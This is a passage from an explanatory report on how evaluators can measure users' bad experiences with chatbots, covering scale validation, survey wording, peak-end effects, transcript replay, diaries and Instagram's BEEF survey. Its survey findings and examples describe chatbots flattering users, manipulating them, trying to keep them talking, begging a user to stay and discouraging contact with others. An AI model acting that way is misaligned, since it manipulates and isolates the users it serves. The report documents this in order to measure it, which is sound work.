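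The next check is to compare groups of people who should score differently. The average score out of 5 was 2.23 for users who saw the AI as a tool or assistant, 3.59 for those who saw it as a confidant and 4.17 for those who saw it as a friend, partner or relative. These differences are big, but the test was easy to pass, because people who have just called an AI their romantic partner will very likely agree that they enjoy intimate interactions with it. Woźniak and colleagues made a more independent comparison by showing some people a video of a user logging in with a password and others a video of a user logging in by brain waves. The average creepiness scores were 22.2 and 35.1, on a scale from 9 to 63.

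Comparing groups is fair only if the items work the same way in each group, a property called measurement invariance. If teenagers and adults interpret "dependent" differently, a gap between their scores may not reflect a difference in dependence. Wei and colleagues found measurement invariance across sexes and stages of schooling.

A scale should also predict something other than its own answers. Bonding scores correlated at 0.44 with the share of users' AI conversations that was emotional, and at 0.27 with the time they spent each day. It makes sense for a measure of bonding to correlate more with the content of conversations than with their length. But users reported all of this themselves, in one sitting. Usage records would be stronger evidence, as would a later survey of whether high scorers went on to have trouble stopping. Studies that follow companion-app users over time can supply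 some of this evidence.

Finally, scores should be stable when nothing has changed. Woźniak and colleagues had 20 people rate the same gadget twice, at least two weeks apart, and the agreement between the two sets of ratings was 0.82 out of 1. With so few people, the true figure could plausibly be between 0.65 and 0.91.

### What Cronbach's alpha measures

Almost every paper on a scale reports Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how well the items hang together. Researchers usually treat 0.70 as acceptable and 0.90 as excellent. For a scale of k items, the formula is:

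alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances ÷ variance of the total score)

Variance is how much people's answers to an item differ, and covariance is how much the answers to two items vary together. Suppose a scale has four items, each with a variance of 1, and the average covariance between two items is 0.5. The variance of the total score is the sum of the four item variances plus twice the covariance of each of the six pairs, or 4 + 12 × 0.5 = 10. Alpha is then 4/3 × (1 − 4/10) = 0.80. If the items were unrelated, the covariances would be 0, the total variance would be 4 and alpha would be 0.

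Alpha measures reliability, and it can be high for reasons that have little to do with validity, such as the number of questions. With eight questions of the same quality, the total variance is 8 + 56 × 0.5 = 36, and alpha rises to 0.89 even though the questions are no better.

Repetition has a similar effect. LLM-D12's relationship items have an alpha of 0.91, and two of them begin "It helps me feel less alone". These two have the highest loadings of all, perhaps partly because people were answering nearly the same question twice.

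A scale can have a high alpha even when its items measure more than one thing. The full bonding inventory has an alpha of 0.905, but a single-factor model fitted the data badly.

A high alpha doesn't show that a scale is valid for everyone who answers it. When Phinnemore and colleagues first tested the voice-assistant scale, alpha was 0.916 and every item had a high loading, but the confirmatory factor analysis failed, with a fit of 0.88 against a required 0.90. Half the participants had never used a voice assistant, and they gave even the ordinary one a fairly high creepiness score (26.0, against 21.9 among users). When the researchers excluded non-users, the fit rose to 0.94, and it reached 0.97 in a new sample of only users. The scale is therefore validated only for people who already use voice assistants.

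Even a scale with better fit may not measure creepiness alone. In the second test, creepiness scores correlated at 0.68 with the older creepiness scale but at −0.78 with a scale of how usable people found the assistant. Phinnemore and colleagues take both correlations as support, since they expected creepier assistants to seem less usable. The results could also mean that the scale partly measures whether people dislike the assistant. One of its items is about whether the assistant offers enough benefits to justify using it, which a clumsy but harmless product would also fail.

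An evaluator could easily make the same mistake with felt manipulation. Suppose the items are "The chatbot annoyed me", "The chatbot irritated me", "The chatbot frustrated me" and "The chatbot got on my nerves". The scale would have an excellent alpha, but it would measure annoyance, so the woman whose chatbot flattered her through an hour of complaints about her sister would score close to zero.

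### Faults in wording

A leading question pushes people towards an answer. "How manipulative was the chatbot?" implies that it was manipulative to some degree. Even a neutral "Did you feel manipulated?" introduces an accusation the user may not have considered, and some will search the conversation for something that fits. Others will say no even if the chatbot guilt-tripped them, because "manipulated" seems too strong a word. Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation, so users are unlikely to share a definition.

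In the 20 interviews behind their scale, Berthiaume and colleagues began with a recent shopping trip and didn't mention manipulation. They then asked what people thought manipulation was and whether it had happened to them. A survey can follow the same order, starting with an open question about the conversation, then asking about particular experiences, and using the word "manipulated" last, if at all.

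A double question combines two claims that a person might want to answer differently. Published scales contain many of them. One item in the shop version of Campbell's scale includes "the retailer tries to be persuasive without being excessively manipulative". Someone who disagrees may think the retailer was too manipulative, or that it wasn't trying to persuade anyone. LLM-D12 includes "It helps me feel less alone, reducing the need to talk to others", which leaves no good answer for a user who feels less alone but phones her friends as often as before. An evaluator concerned with isolation would particularly want to identify such users.

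Agreement bias is the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. If every item describes a bad experience, people with this tendency will seem to have had more of them. The traditional remedy is to word some items in the opposite direction and reverse their scores. Van Nimwegen and colleagues did this with about half of their candidate items.

In practice, reversed items often work badly. Yankouskaya and colleagues started with eight, and seven failed a basic check that people with higher dependence overall also score higher on the item. Chen and colleagues removed all of theirs because the items formed a separate factor that reflected their wording rather than their content. Reversed items may not always be needed, either. According to the survey platform PsyToolkit, the developers of a scale of scepticism about advertising added negative items to prevent bias, then found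 that the items made no difference in their samples.

Dropping reverse-worded questions leaves any bias toward agreeing in the scores. All 20 items of the bonding inventory are worded in the same direction, and so are 11 of the 12 in LLM-D12. It is often better to avoid agree/disagree answers and give each question its own, such as a range from "completely fair" to "very unfair". The draft questions below do this for the six constructs. Nobody has validated them, and a full scale would need several for each construct.

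| Construct | Draft question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Felt manipulation | Did the chatbot try to influence you in any way? If so, how fair was the way it did this? | Completely fair to very unfair |
| Unease | How comfortable or uncomfortable did this conversation make you feel? | Very comfortable to very uncomfortable |
| Feeling misled | How accurate was the impression that the chatbot gave you? | Completely accurate to very inaccurate |
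| Feeling dismissed | How seriously did the chatbot take what you told it? | Completely seriously to not at all |
| Unwanted dependence | Over the past month, would you have liked to rely on the chatbot more, less or about the same? | Much more to much less |
| Later regret | Looking back, how do you feel about having had this conversation? | Very glad to very sorry |

The questions also need a trial with a few users who explain what they took each one to mean. For example, users may report unease because a conversation was creepy or because its subject was painful, so the question on unease needs an open follow-up about the cause. Most of the questions are about a whole conversation, so users can answer them only once it is over. Ratings taken during a conversation need a different and much shorter format.

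### The dispute over addiction

Some of the earliest scales for dependence on chatbots came from addiction research. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale has 11 items based on the criteria for internet gaming disorder in the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis. The items cover preoccupation, withdrawal, tolerance (needing more and more), loss of control, conflict with other parts of life, and using the chatbot to change one's mood.

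Yankouskaya and colleagues think this borrows too much from the criteria for addiction, which can make sensible habits look like symptoms. People may use language models heavily to work faster, think something through or find comfort without being ill. The researchers cite studies in which users of companions such as Replika formed stable, deliberate relationships without losing control or coming to harm. On this view, dependence on an AI is a level of reliance that may become a problem in some circumstances, and an evaluator needs separate evidence that it has become one.

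They also cite their own data as evidence that dependence on language models is something new, because several items that resembled symptoms of internet addiction, including one on time spent, dropped out during testing. That inference is weak, because the item on time was one of the seven reversed items that failed. It originally read "I spend more time on LLM than originally planned". After a pilot with 27 people, the researchers wanted less confrontational wording and changed it to "I spend exactly the time and have the conversations I need, without exceeding". The new version is reversed, asks about two things at once and is hard to follow, so its failure is little evidence about whether dependent users lose track of time.

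Other results suggest some overlap. People who scored higher for internet addiction also scored higher on both kinds of dependency, even after the researchers controlled for trust in the model and attitudes to AI. The relationship was moderate, which fits the view that internet addiction and dependency are related but distinct.

The objection is strongest against criteria that would also fit a harmless pleasure. Someone who chats with a companion every evening because it cheers her up is using it to change her mood, and she may think about it during the day, but both could also be true of singing in a choir. Loss of control and conflict fit a harmless pleasure less easily. A user who keeps meaning to stop at eleven and is still typing at two has a problem by her own standards, whether or not a psychiatrist would call it an addiction. For measuring unwanted dependence, it seems reasonable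 to borrow the questions on control and conflict, leave out the rest and avoid describing anyone as addicted based on a score. The blunt item that Yankouskaya and colleagues abandoned after the pilot would be a good starting point.

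## Recording how a conversation feels while it happens

A questionnaire completed after a conversation records what the person remembers of it. If the woman who quarrelled with her sister rates how comfortable she felt the next morning, she bases her rating mostly on a few moments she recalls, not on an average of the hour's replies. An evaluator who wants to know which reply upset her, or how long the feeling lasted, has to ask closer to the time.

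The timing of a question also affects what the answers depend on. Hertzum and Hornbæk's *Frustration* (2023) describes a study in which Katie Bessière and colleagues asked 144 computer users about their frustration at several points. Frustration with a single incident depended mostly on the situation, such as the task's importance and the time lost. Frustration with the whole session depended mostly on people's attitudes to computers and their confidence in using them. In each case the main factor explained only about 15% of the variation, but an evaluator who asks only about the session would still get answers that reflect the user more, and the computer less, than answers about single incidents do.

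### Experienced and remembered feeling

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished experienced feeling, which people have from moment to moment, from remembered feeling, which they report when they look back. *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes* (Fredrickson and Kahneman, 1993) compared the two by showing 32 students film clips, some pleasant, such as penguins diving off a glacier, and some horrible, such as an amputation. The students moved a slider to show how good or bad they felt, and a computer recorded its position every second. After each clip, they rated the whole experience. Each clip had a short version and one about three times as long, and each student saw only one version.

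The overall ratings followed the most intense moment and the last ten seconds, a pattern known as the peak-end rule. For the unpleasant clips, the overall rating correlated at 0.76 with the peak, 0.66 with the end and 0.25 with the length. The correlation with length vanished once the researchers took the peak and end into account. Longer unpleasant clips seemed worse only because people felt worse as the clips went on. The longer version of a clip of a puppy playing with a flower got a slightly lower rating for pleasure than the short version.

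Suppose a user rates her discomfort from 0 to 10 after each of ten chatbot replies. She rates it 1 after nine of them and 6 after one in the middle that mocks her.

average = (9 × 1 + 6) ÷ 10 = 1.5

mean of peak and end = (6 + 1) ÷ 2 = 3.5

If the peak-end rule holds, she will remember the conversation as more than twice as uncomfortable as it was on average. Ten more replies rated 1 would lower the average to 1.25 but leave the peak-end figure at 3.5. If the mocking reply came last, the average would still be 1.5, but the peak-end figure would be 6. The two figures can also rank products differently. A chatbot whose replies are all rated 2 is worse than this one on average but better by the peak-end rule.

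The better figure depends on the case. One cruel reply can reasonably outweigh nine dull ones, and what the user remembers probably has more effect on whether she comes back. But remembered feeling is a poor measure of mild discomfort that lasts for hours.

The evidence for the peak-end rule is strong, with some qualifications. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results and found that peak and end together correlated at 0.58 with people's overall judgements, while duration had almost no effect. But the average over the whole experience predicted those judgements about as well. People with a bad average usually have a bad peak too, so it is hard to tell which one a judgement reflects.

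The peak-end rule also seems weaker in everyday life. In *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025) asked 1,889 people in Germany and Poland several times a day for four weeks how happy they felt, then asked them to look back. When the final question was about happiness in general, the average of the earlier answers had a weight of 0.52 in the statistical model, compared with 0.13 for the happiest moment and 0.14 for the last. When the question asked people to estimate their average answer, the average had a weight of 0.67 and the happiest and last moments had almost none, though people's best day or week still had some influence. An evaluator who wants to know how a conversation typically felt should therefore ask explicitly how it felt on average.

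Careful wording did not remove every distortion. People remembered more anxiety than they had reported at the time. The gap was 1.2 standard deviations when they were asked about the past four weeks and 0.67 when they were asked for their average answer. They overstated stress in the same way. These results cover weeks rather than single conversations, but they suggest that questionnaires about bad feelings tend to overstate how bad people felt on average.

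The end of a conversation may also matter less if the user expects another one. In a 1991 study that Fredrickson and Kahneman describe, new acquaintances talked in three half-hour sessions, then watched parts of the conversation on video and rated how they had felt. Those who thought they had finished judged the relationship largely by how they had felt in the last session, but those who expected to continue on another day did not. Users of a companion app nearly always expect to continue, so the rule may predict their view of the relationship less well than their view of a single bad evening.

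### Scales for momentary feeling

A 13-item scale takes too long to complete between two chatbot replies. The shortest way to describe affect, or momentary feeling, is with two ratings, valence and arousal. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is, and arousal is how activated the person is. Fear is unpleasant with high arousal, boredom is unpleasant with low arousal, and calm is pleasant with low arousal.

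The Self-Assessment Manikin, which Margaret Bradley and Peter Lang described in 1994, uses cartoon figures instead of words. One row runs from smiling to frowning, and another from agitated to sleepy. In a third row, the figure grows from tiny to huge, and people mark how much in control they feel. The scale takes seconds to complete and needs little translation, though most people need the last two rows explained. The third row may be useful in studies of manipulation, since the other two don't measure control.

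The Positive and Negative Affect Schedule, or PANAS, is a list of 20 words such as "inspired", "nervous" and "ashamed". People rate how strongly they feel each one, and the positive and negative words give separate scores, so a user can report being both excited and guilty. Even the ten-word version is too long to repeat after every reply, but it works well before and after a conversation. Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) used it this way in *SENSE-7*, with office workers talking to chatbots. Before the conversation, people who came with a personal problem scored about 1.6 points higher on negative feeling, on a scale from 5 to 25, than those who came for information. Without that first measurement, an evaluator might have blamed the chatbot for distress people already felt.

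None of these scales can identify felt manipulation, unease or the other experiences in the list of six. Unease and anger are both unpleasant with fairly high arousal, and flattery is pleasant even when manipulative. Affect ratings are more useful for finding the moments an evaluator should ask about.

### Replaying the transcript

The least intrusive method is to review the conversation with the user immediately after it ends. The evaluator shows the user each reply and asks her to mark any that felt wrong and explain why. This takes a few minutes per conversation, and the user has to be willing to share the transcript.

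The most common problem with rating a conversation afterwards is hindsight. A participant may decide by the end that the chatbot was flattering her, and then mark down compliments she enjoyed at the time. It helps to ask her both how each reply felt when she first read it and how it seems to her now. A difference between the answers is useful because people often recognise manipulation only later.

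SENSE-7, a collection of conversations by Suh and colleagues, used a form of replay. The researchers recruited employees of a large technology company and randomly assigned each to one of four chatbots, built on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2. Over about four weeks, participants used their chatbot whenever they wanted help and had at least five conversations with it. After each conversation, they rated every reply for empathy, from "very poor" to "very good", or marked empathy as not relevant. They rated empathy overall and then seven aspects of it, such as understanding the user's feelings and remembering earlier details. The 109 people who finished the study provided 695 conversations, averaging ten replies each.

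That comes to about 80 ratings per conversation, and one rating per reply might have been nearly enough. Where all seven aspects applied, Cronbach's alpha was 0.96, and people rated one aspect as poor and another as good in only 8.4% of replies. Some of this agreement may come from tired people giving every aspect the same rating.

Ratings varied a lot from reply to reply. Participants considered empathy relevant to only 45.9% of replies. When a conversation contained at least one poor reply, its overall rating was 0.66 points lower on the five-point scale, after adjusting for the chatbot and the participant's characteristics. This resembles a peak effect, but a poor reply also lowers the average, so the result doesn't test for one. Participants had also marked the poor reply just before rating the whole conversation, which would have reminded them of it.

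The chatbot, the topic, the presence of a poor reply, and participants' age, gender, empathy and attitudes to AI together explained 29% of the variation in overall ratings. Allowing for each participant's general tendency to rate high or low raised this to 50%, so about a fifth of the variation came from lasting differences between people that those traits did not explain. An evaluator should have each person rate several conversations, so that one harsh rater doesn't make a chatbot look bad.

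Participants' comments explain some of these differences. One person marked replies down for not offering videos, which they had never asked for. Another felt guilty about suing their sister. The chatbot said it couldn't help and suggested a professional or someone they trusted, which the participant called "a 'cry out' for help met with 'I can't help you'".

SENSE-7 is better evidence about the method than about harm. Participants rated the chatbot's empathy, not their own discomfort, and they tended to like AI. Only 20 of the 672 conversations that the researchers could anonymise had an average rating of poor or very poor. A study of bad experiences would need far more conversations or a focus on difficult topics.

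### Diaries and phone prompts

In a diary study, users write an entry when something happens or at a fixed time, such as bedtime. Diaries are inexpensive and can run for weeks, but people forget entries or fill in several days at once. Bedtime entries also rely on memory. *How was your day?* (Neubauer et al., 2020) found that people rated their negative feelings as more intense at the end of the day than they had on average during it, although both kinds of rating could distinguish good days from bad ones.

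In Hertzum and Hornbæk's frustration log, people record each problem much closer to when it happens. Hertzum and Hornbæk asked 234 people, recruited through a crowdwork website, to use their computers as usual for an hour and file a report whenever something frustrated them. In each report, participants entered what they were trying to do and why, how important it was, what went wrong, how they dealt with it, how much time they lost, and how frustrating it was from 1 to 9. After ten minutes without a report, they got a pop-up and a sound as a reminder, and could reply that nothing had happened. At the end, they went over their reports and said whether each problem had happened before.

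In that hour, 37% of participants logged nothing and 56% logged one incident. The median frustration was 7, so most logged incidents were quite annoying. An evaluator could use nearly the same form for chatbots by replacing the question about lost time with a copy of the reply and a question about how it felt.

Letting people report nothing is probably important. In a 2004 study by Irina Ceaparu and colleagues, participants had to report at least three frustrating experiences, and these took up about half of their computer time. Hertzum and Hornbæk, who suspected that a minimum inflates the count, found a loss of 11% to 20%. But the minimum can't explain the whole difference, because Jonathan Lazar and colleagues found a loss of 44% among office workers in 2006, apparently without a minimum. Computers have also improved since then.

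Reminders and long forms also cause problems. Hertzum and Hornbæk discarded 22 of 207 reports, mostly because people had responded to a reminder by reporting that nothing had happened. Four questions required answers of at least 50 characters, and some participants may not have bothered to write that much about a small irritation.

*Computers as Bad Social Actors* (Alberts, Lyngs and Van Kleek, 2024) studied something closer to experienced harm. For up to a week, 11 people recorded every app notification whose wording bothered them, what was wrong with it and how they would improve it. They made 125 entries, with a median of eight per person. The researchers had earlier asked 80 people to recall such notifications. The median was one example, and nobody gave more than three.

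The entries also included circumstances that make an innocent message hurtful and that a transcript would not contain. One participant had just climbed a mountain for the first time and felt proud, until an app notified them that they had reached 73% of their step goal. Another used to drink more than they liked, and got a notification at 3 p.m. about ordering alcohol.

Alberts and colleagues call their method experience sampling, but participants decided when to make an entry, as in a diary. In the stricter form of experience sampling, a phone prompts people at random times to record how they feel at that moment. Random prompts also capture mild and neutral moments that people would usually not write down, so they are better for estimating how common a feeling is.

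Random prompts constantly interrupt people, who ignore many of them. In Scharbert and colleagues' largest sample, participants got four prompts a day for four weeks, or about 112, and answered 66 on average. Random prompts also miss most conversations with chatbots. If someone chats for half an hour a day within the nine hours when prompts can arrive, about six of the 112 will come during a chat (112 × 0.5 ÷ 9). The study's prompts stopped at 6 p.m., so they would have missed the woman's late-night conversation. It is more efficient for the chatbot's app to prompt people during or just after randomly selected conversations.

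### Measuring during the conversation

Turn-by-turn ratings show how a feeling develops. After each reply, the user taps a point between "unpleasant" and "pleasant" before continuing. The software is simple, but the taps interrupt the user every minute or so. The students in Fredrickson and Kahneman's study could move a slider easily because they had nothing else to do, whereas a chatbot user is reading and typing. Many users will start tapping the same point each time to get past the question. Asking after a random third of the replies is less annoying, but in the earlier example it would have a two-in-three chance of missing the one reply that mocked the user.

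In a think-aloud session, the user says what she is thinking while an observer listens and prompts her if she goes quiet. This can reveal what she thinks the chatbot is trying to achieve, which no rating can. But each session needs an observer or a recording that somebody has to analyse, so most studies can run only a few. People also tend to fall silent when they are absorbed, and few would talk to an AI partner as they normally do with a stranger in the room.

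In a study by Ceaparu and colleagues, 59 students logged their own frustrations and then observed 52 other people, who thought aloud as they worked. Both groups lost about 50% of their time and reported about 3.4 incidents per person. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because everyone had to report at least three incidents and the observers had just done the same exercise.

Physiological and facial measures don't require the user to answer questions, but she has to wear sensors or have a camera pointed at her face. Skin sensors detect the slight sweating that comes with arousal, and software or electrodes can detect a frown. The equipment takes a reading every second and can pick up feelings the user wouldn't admit to. But the readings are ambiguous. Sweating increases with delight as well as dread, a frown may only mean that a reply is hard to follow, and many people's faces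 barely move when they read. These measures can help an evaluator choose moments to ask about in a replay, but they can't establish that someone felt misled.

### When the question creates the feeling

A user who has to rate her unease after every reply will start looking for reasons to feel uneasy. Researchers call this reactivity, meaning that measuring something changes it.

Taking part in SENSE-7 changed what at least one participant wanted from the chatbot. Before each conversation, participants read definitions of the seven aspects of empathy and said how much empathy they wanted. One participant had originally expected only remarks such as "I am so sorry", but after a first conversation and reading the definitions, wanted more empathy, in a subtler form. Alberts and colleagues asked participants to switch on all their notifications and look out for annoying ones, so their 125 entries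 don't show how often notifications bother people in ordinary life.

Fredrickson and Kahneman's second experiment is more reassuring. Another 96 students watched the same clips without the slider and ranked them at the end. Among those who knew about the ranking in advance, the rankings closely matched the slider group's ratings, with correlations of 0.81 for pleasant clips and 0.86 for unpleasant ones. So continuous rating didn't much change which clips people thought were worse, though it could have made every clip feel worse, which a ranking can't show. The result also may not carry over to conversations, because a suspicious user writes different messages and gets different replies, while a film stays the same however the viewer feels.

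Neutral questions reduce the problem. Hertzum and Hornbæk left frustration out of their recruitment announcement, and an evaluator can ask how pleasant a reply was instead of how creepy. An evaluator can also easily estimate the effect of the ratings by randomly choosing some users to give none during the conversation, then giving everyone the same questionnaire at the end. If the groups are large and 20% of the users who gave ratings report unease, compared with 12% of the others, the ratings probably added about eight percentage points. Comparing the two groups' transcripts will show whether the ratings also changed how people talked to the chatbot.

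### Which method suits which question

| What the evaluator wants to know | Method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Which replies felt wrong | Transcript replay straight after the conversation | Hindsight changes the ratings |
| How discomfort grew or faded | Turn-by-turn ratings, with a comparison group that gives none | The ratings create discomfort |
| What the user thought the chatbot was doing | Thinking aloud with a small group | Users hold back in front of an observer |
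| How common a feeling is in everyday use | Prompts during or after randomly chosen conversations | Users ignore the prompts |
| What uncommon bad experiences are like, and in what circumstances they happen | A diary or log in which users can report nothing | Mild experiences go unrecorded |
| Whether mood changed over a conversation | PANAS before and after | Mood can change for other reasons |
| When the user was most aroused | Physiological measures, followed by a replay | The cause of the arousal is unclear |
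| How the user will remember the conversation | A short questionnaire a day or more later | Peaks and endings may dominate the answer |

Most evaluators should start with transcript replay, using one rating per reply and a space for comments. It doesn't disturb the conversation, and it connects each complaint to a reply that developers can examine. Collecting turn-by-turn ratings during the conversation is worth the interruption mainly when the order of events matters, such as when checking whether a user was already uncomfortable before the chatbot begged her to stay.

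## Surveying users about bad experiences

Reviewing transcripts with users shows which replies upset them, but not how many users have bad experiences. To estimate that number, an evaluator has to ask a random sample of users about their recent experiences.

One well-documented model is the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF), a survey Instagram ran in the summer of 2021. Internal slides that became public as a lawsuit exhibit describe its questions, sampling and main results (Instagram, 2024). Tansa's *Uploaded and Re-Uploaded* reports 270,000 responses. Much of the survey's design carries over to chatbots, although most bad experiences on Instagram come from other users, while a chatbot's replies come from the product itself.

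### How Instagram's survey worked

Instagram already had a survey called TRIPS, which focused on experiences that broke its policies. For BEEF, the researchers gathered complaints from every source they had, including interviews, user reports and app store reviews, and settled on 22 issues. Some were close to policy categories, such as hate and nudity. Others included feeling worse about yourself because of other people's posts, seeing too many ads, and having the app crash.

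Each respondent got five of the 22 questions, chosen at random. Every question began with "Have you" or "Has anyone", and most asked whether something had ever happened. Respondents could answer that it had happened in the past week, longer ago, or not at all. The results counted only experiences from the past week.

The survey includes a "longer ago" option to make the figures for the past week more accurate. According to the guide to TRIPS, which Bejar (2023) made public in *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents*, this option reduces over-reporting. Someone who had an awful experience three weeks ago wants to mention it, and may well say yes if the only choices are yes and no.

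A one-week recall period is a compromise. People remember a week better than a year, and a week includes both working days and a weekend. But a survey about one week will catch few experiences that happen to a person once a year, so studying those experiences requires more respondents.

When people reported an issue, the software picked one of their issues at random and asked where on Instagram it happened, how many times, which emotions the person felt, how long the feeling lasted, whether they felt supported by Instagram, and what they did about it. These details can change an evaluator's priorities. For example, seeing too many political posts ranked 12th of the 22 issues by the share of people affected, but 7th once the researchers multiplied that share by how often it happened.

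The researchers also surveyed a holdout group, a set of users from whom a company withholds new features. They needed this group to tell whether a change in the results came from their own work or from something else, such as an election. Users with the new features were less likely than the holdout group to report disturbing violent images or trouble posting, but more likely to report worries about their data. The comparison measures only the effect of the new features, not the effect of Instagram itself, because both groups were using Instagram.

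### What the headline figure means

In the survey, 51.6% of respondents had experienced at least one of their five issues in the past week. If people answered accurately, the share who had experienced any of the 22 must be higher, because nobody was asked about the other 17. Suppose someone had experienced exactly three issues. The chance that none of the three came up in their five questions is:

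(19 × 18 × 17 × 16 × 15) ÷ (22 × 21 × 20 × 19 × 18) = 0.44

The survey would miss 44% of people with three issues and 77% of those with only one. If everyone affected had exactly three issues, the true share would be about 92% (51.6 ÷ 0.56), compared with about 62% if everyone affected had six. The undercount therefore depends on how much bad experiences cluster in the same people.

The 51.6% figure includes people whose app froze, so it doesn't measure how many users were seriously harmed. It also counts people who felt that too few others see what they share, which 25.7% of users without creator status reported. An evaluator should publish the rate for each issue and leave ordinary product complaints out of any total.

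The figure became famous through Arturo Bejar, who led Facebook's work on user safety until 2015 and returned as a consultant to Instagram from 2019 to 2021. He told the US Senate, in *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), that 51% of users had a negative experience every week. Only 1% of those reported the content, and only 2% of the people who reported it got it taken down. For 10,000 users, that means:

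| Stage | Users |
|---|---|
| Had a bad experience in the past week | 5,100 |
| Reported it | 51 |
| Got the content taken down | About 1 |

A company that counted removals would find one case for every 5,100 that the survey found. The comparison is a little unfair, because a user can't report a crash or a shortage of viewers as offensive content. When Bejar emailed these figures to Mark Zuckerberg in 2021, he also didn't explain how he got the 1% and the 2%. But even if the true reporting rate were ten times higher, reports would still miss 90% of the experiences.

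Part of the gap exists because many bad experiences don't break any policy. Bejar testified that at Facebook, before he left in 2015, "well over 90%" of the issues people reported did not technically break a policy. In half of the cases that teenagers flagged as their most intense bad experiences, the content looked harmless to his team. His email gave a later example from Instagram, where someone commented "Get back to the kitchen" on his 16-year-old daughter's post about cars. The comment upset her deeply but was far from breaking any rule.

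The 90% figure covers only people who chose to report something, on a different product and several years earlier, so it doesn't tell us how many of the bad experiences in BEEF involved a rule violation. In the same email, Bejar wrote that the company didn't know what share of the content people experienced as harassment, racism or misinformation broke its policies, and he asked for research to find out.

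### Where the survey went wrong

Bejar's email also said that 24.4% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week. The research team later revised this to 13%. Bejar explains that the first figure was a share of the teenagers who had reported at least one bad experience, not of all teenagers. Instagram's slides describe who answered the age question slightly differently, but the arithmetic supports his explanation, since 54.1% of that age group had at least one issue, and 54.1% of 24.4% is 13.2%. The same correction would lower his figure for teenagers who were bullied from 21.8% to about 12%. An evaluator should write down the denominator of every percentage before sharing it, especially if some people skipped part of the survey.

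Drop-out makes the age figures even less certain. The researchers asked for age at the end, so they had it for only the 67.5% of respondents who finished. People with a bad experience had to answer the follow-up questions first and may have been more likely to quit than other respondents, which would make the rates by age too low. Asking for age at the start would have avoided this.

Some questions were also very broad. Respondents counted as targets of bullying if anyone had insulted or disrespected them, contacted them inappropriately, damaged their reputation, threatened them or left them out. Researchers at Yale who had worked with Facebook on bullying defined it as intentional, usually repeated aggression based on an imbalance of power. One rude comment from a stranger would count in the survey but probably not under that definition. The broad question is still useful for measuring how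 often people feel badly treated, as long as nobody presents the result as the rate of bullying under the stricter definition.

Meta, which owns Instagram, has used this kind of weakness to play down its surveys. *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude Images* (Rozen, 2026) reports that Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" in a 2025 deposition, and that a Meta spokesman stressed that the 19% figure came from users' accounts of their experiences, not from a review of posts. Meta spoke more favorably of surveys in 2023, when a spokesperson credited "surveys like these" with leading to features such as warnings on hurtful comments, according to The Record's *Meta whistleblower testimony adds fuel to push for online kids safety bill*.

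The objection is somewhat valid when a survey is used to count events, since users can misremember or misunderstand what they saw. It is much weaker when a survey asks about feelings, which no review of posts could count. Reviewing content also has limits. Mosseri said most sexually explicit images were in private messages, which many users don't want the company to read. Nearly everything people say to a chatbot is private in the same way.

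### What surveys of chatbot users have found

Several surveys have asked the public about chatbots, but most of their questions are about opinions or overall effects. *Close encounters of the AI kind* (2025), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, comes closest to asking about specific bad experiences. It surveyed 500 American adults who used language models. In one half of the sample, 21% said they had felt manipulated by the model, and 17% said that using one had hurt their emotional or physical health. In the other half, 33% said they had felt they were becoming too dependent on it for answers, and 23% said they had made a significant mistake or bad decision because they relied on wrong information.

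Only 239 people got the question about manipulation, so the margin of error is 7.5 points and the true figure could plausibly be from 13.5% to 28.5%. The question also covered any past experience, so someone who felt manipulated once, two years earlier, counts the same as someone who feels it every night, though just 4% said it had happened "a lot of times".

Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) covers 1,000 people who had used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes in the previous six months. The definition is loose, since it includes using a chatbot for entertainment, and 83% of the sample had used ChatGPT compared with 8% for the companion app Character.AI. They said that at times their chatbot:

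| What the chatbot did | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Agreed with them too much | 35% |
| Wanted to keep them talking | 27% |
| Made them feel less in touch with reality | 15% |
| Made them feel lonely | 7% |
| Discouraged them from talking with other people | 6% |
| Hurt their feelings | 4% |

Far more people noticed a chatbot flattering them or trying to keep them talking than felt hurt. This is consistent with many people noticing questionable behaviour without minding it much. An evaluator who asked only about hurt feelings would conclude that almost nothing was wrong. After using AI, 77% said they often or sometimes felt better and 16% said they often or sometimes felt worse. These groups can overlap because the same person may have both good and bad conversations.

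The USC Neely Center runs a repeated national survey of people's positive and negative experiences with AI, but the survey's page still shows results from autumn 2023, which predate all of today's models. In the October 2023 results, published as *Tracking Chat-Based AI Tool Adoption, Uses, and Experiences*, 51% of chatbot users called these tools at least somewhat harmful, and 11% very or extremely harmful. The question was "How harmful do you find AI applications such as ChatGPT, Bard, or Bing Chat?" Asked to explain, people mainly mentioned lost jobs, cheating at school and inaccurate information. A user who has never had a bad conversation could reasonably answer "very harmful", so the 51% doesn't measure experienced harm.

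Newer surveys by the Pew Research Center have a similar limitation. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 adults whether chatbots help or hurt various parts of their lives. Few said that chatbots helped or hurt their happiness or relationships. But good and bad experiences can cancel out in an answer about the overall effect, and about half of the sample didn't use chatbots. Pew Research Center's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (2026) reports what the public thinks happens to other people, so it measures the reputation of chatbots. In that report, 29% thought chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them to deal with stress, and 22% thought they do more to help.

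All of these surveys covered only adults, so they leave out a large group of users. Robb's *AI Companions* reports a 2025 survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, of whom 72% had used AI companions.

### Adapting the questions to chatbots

None of these chatbot surveys asked users which specific bad experiences they had had in the past week. An evaluator can ask this by applying Instagram's survey format to the six experiences defined earlier. The draft questions below ask whether something has happened, while the earlier drafts ask how strongly a person felt about one conversation. The new questions need the same testing as the earlier ones before anyone relies on them.

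| Experience | Draft question |
|---|---|
| Felt manipulation | Has the chatbot ever tried to influence you in a way that seemed unfair? |
| Unease | Has the way the chatbot talked to you ever made you uneasy? |
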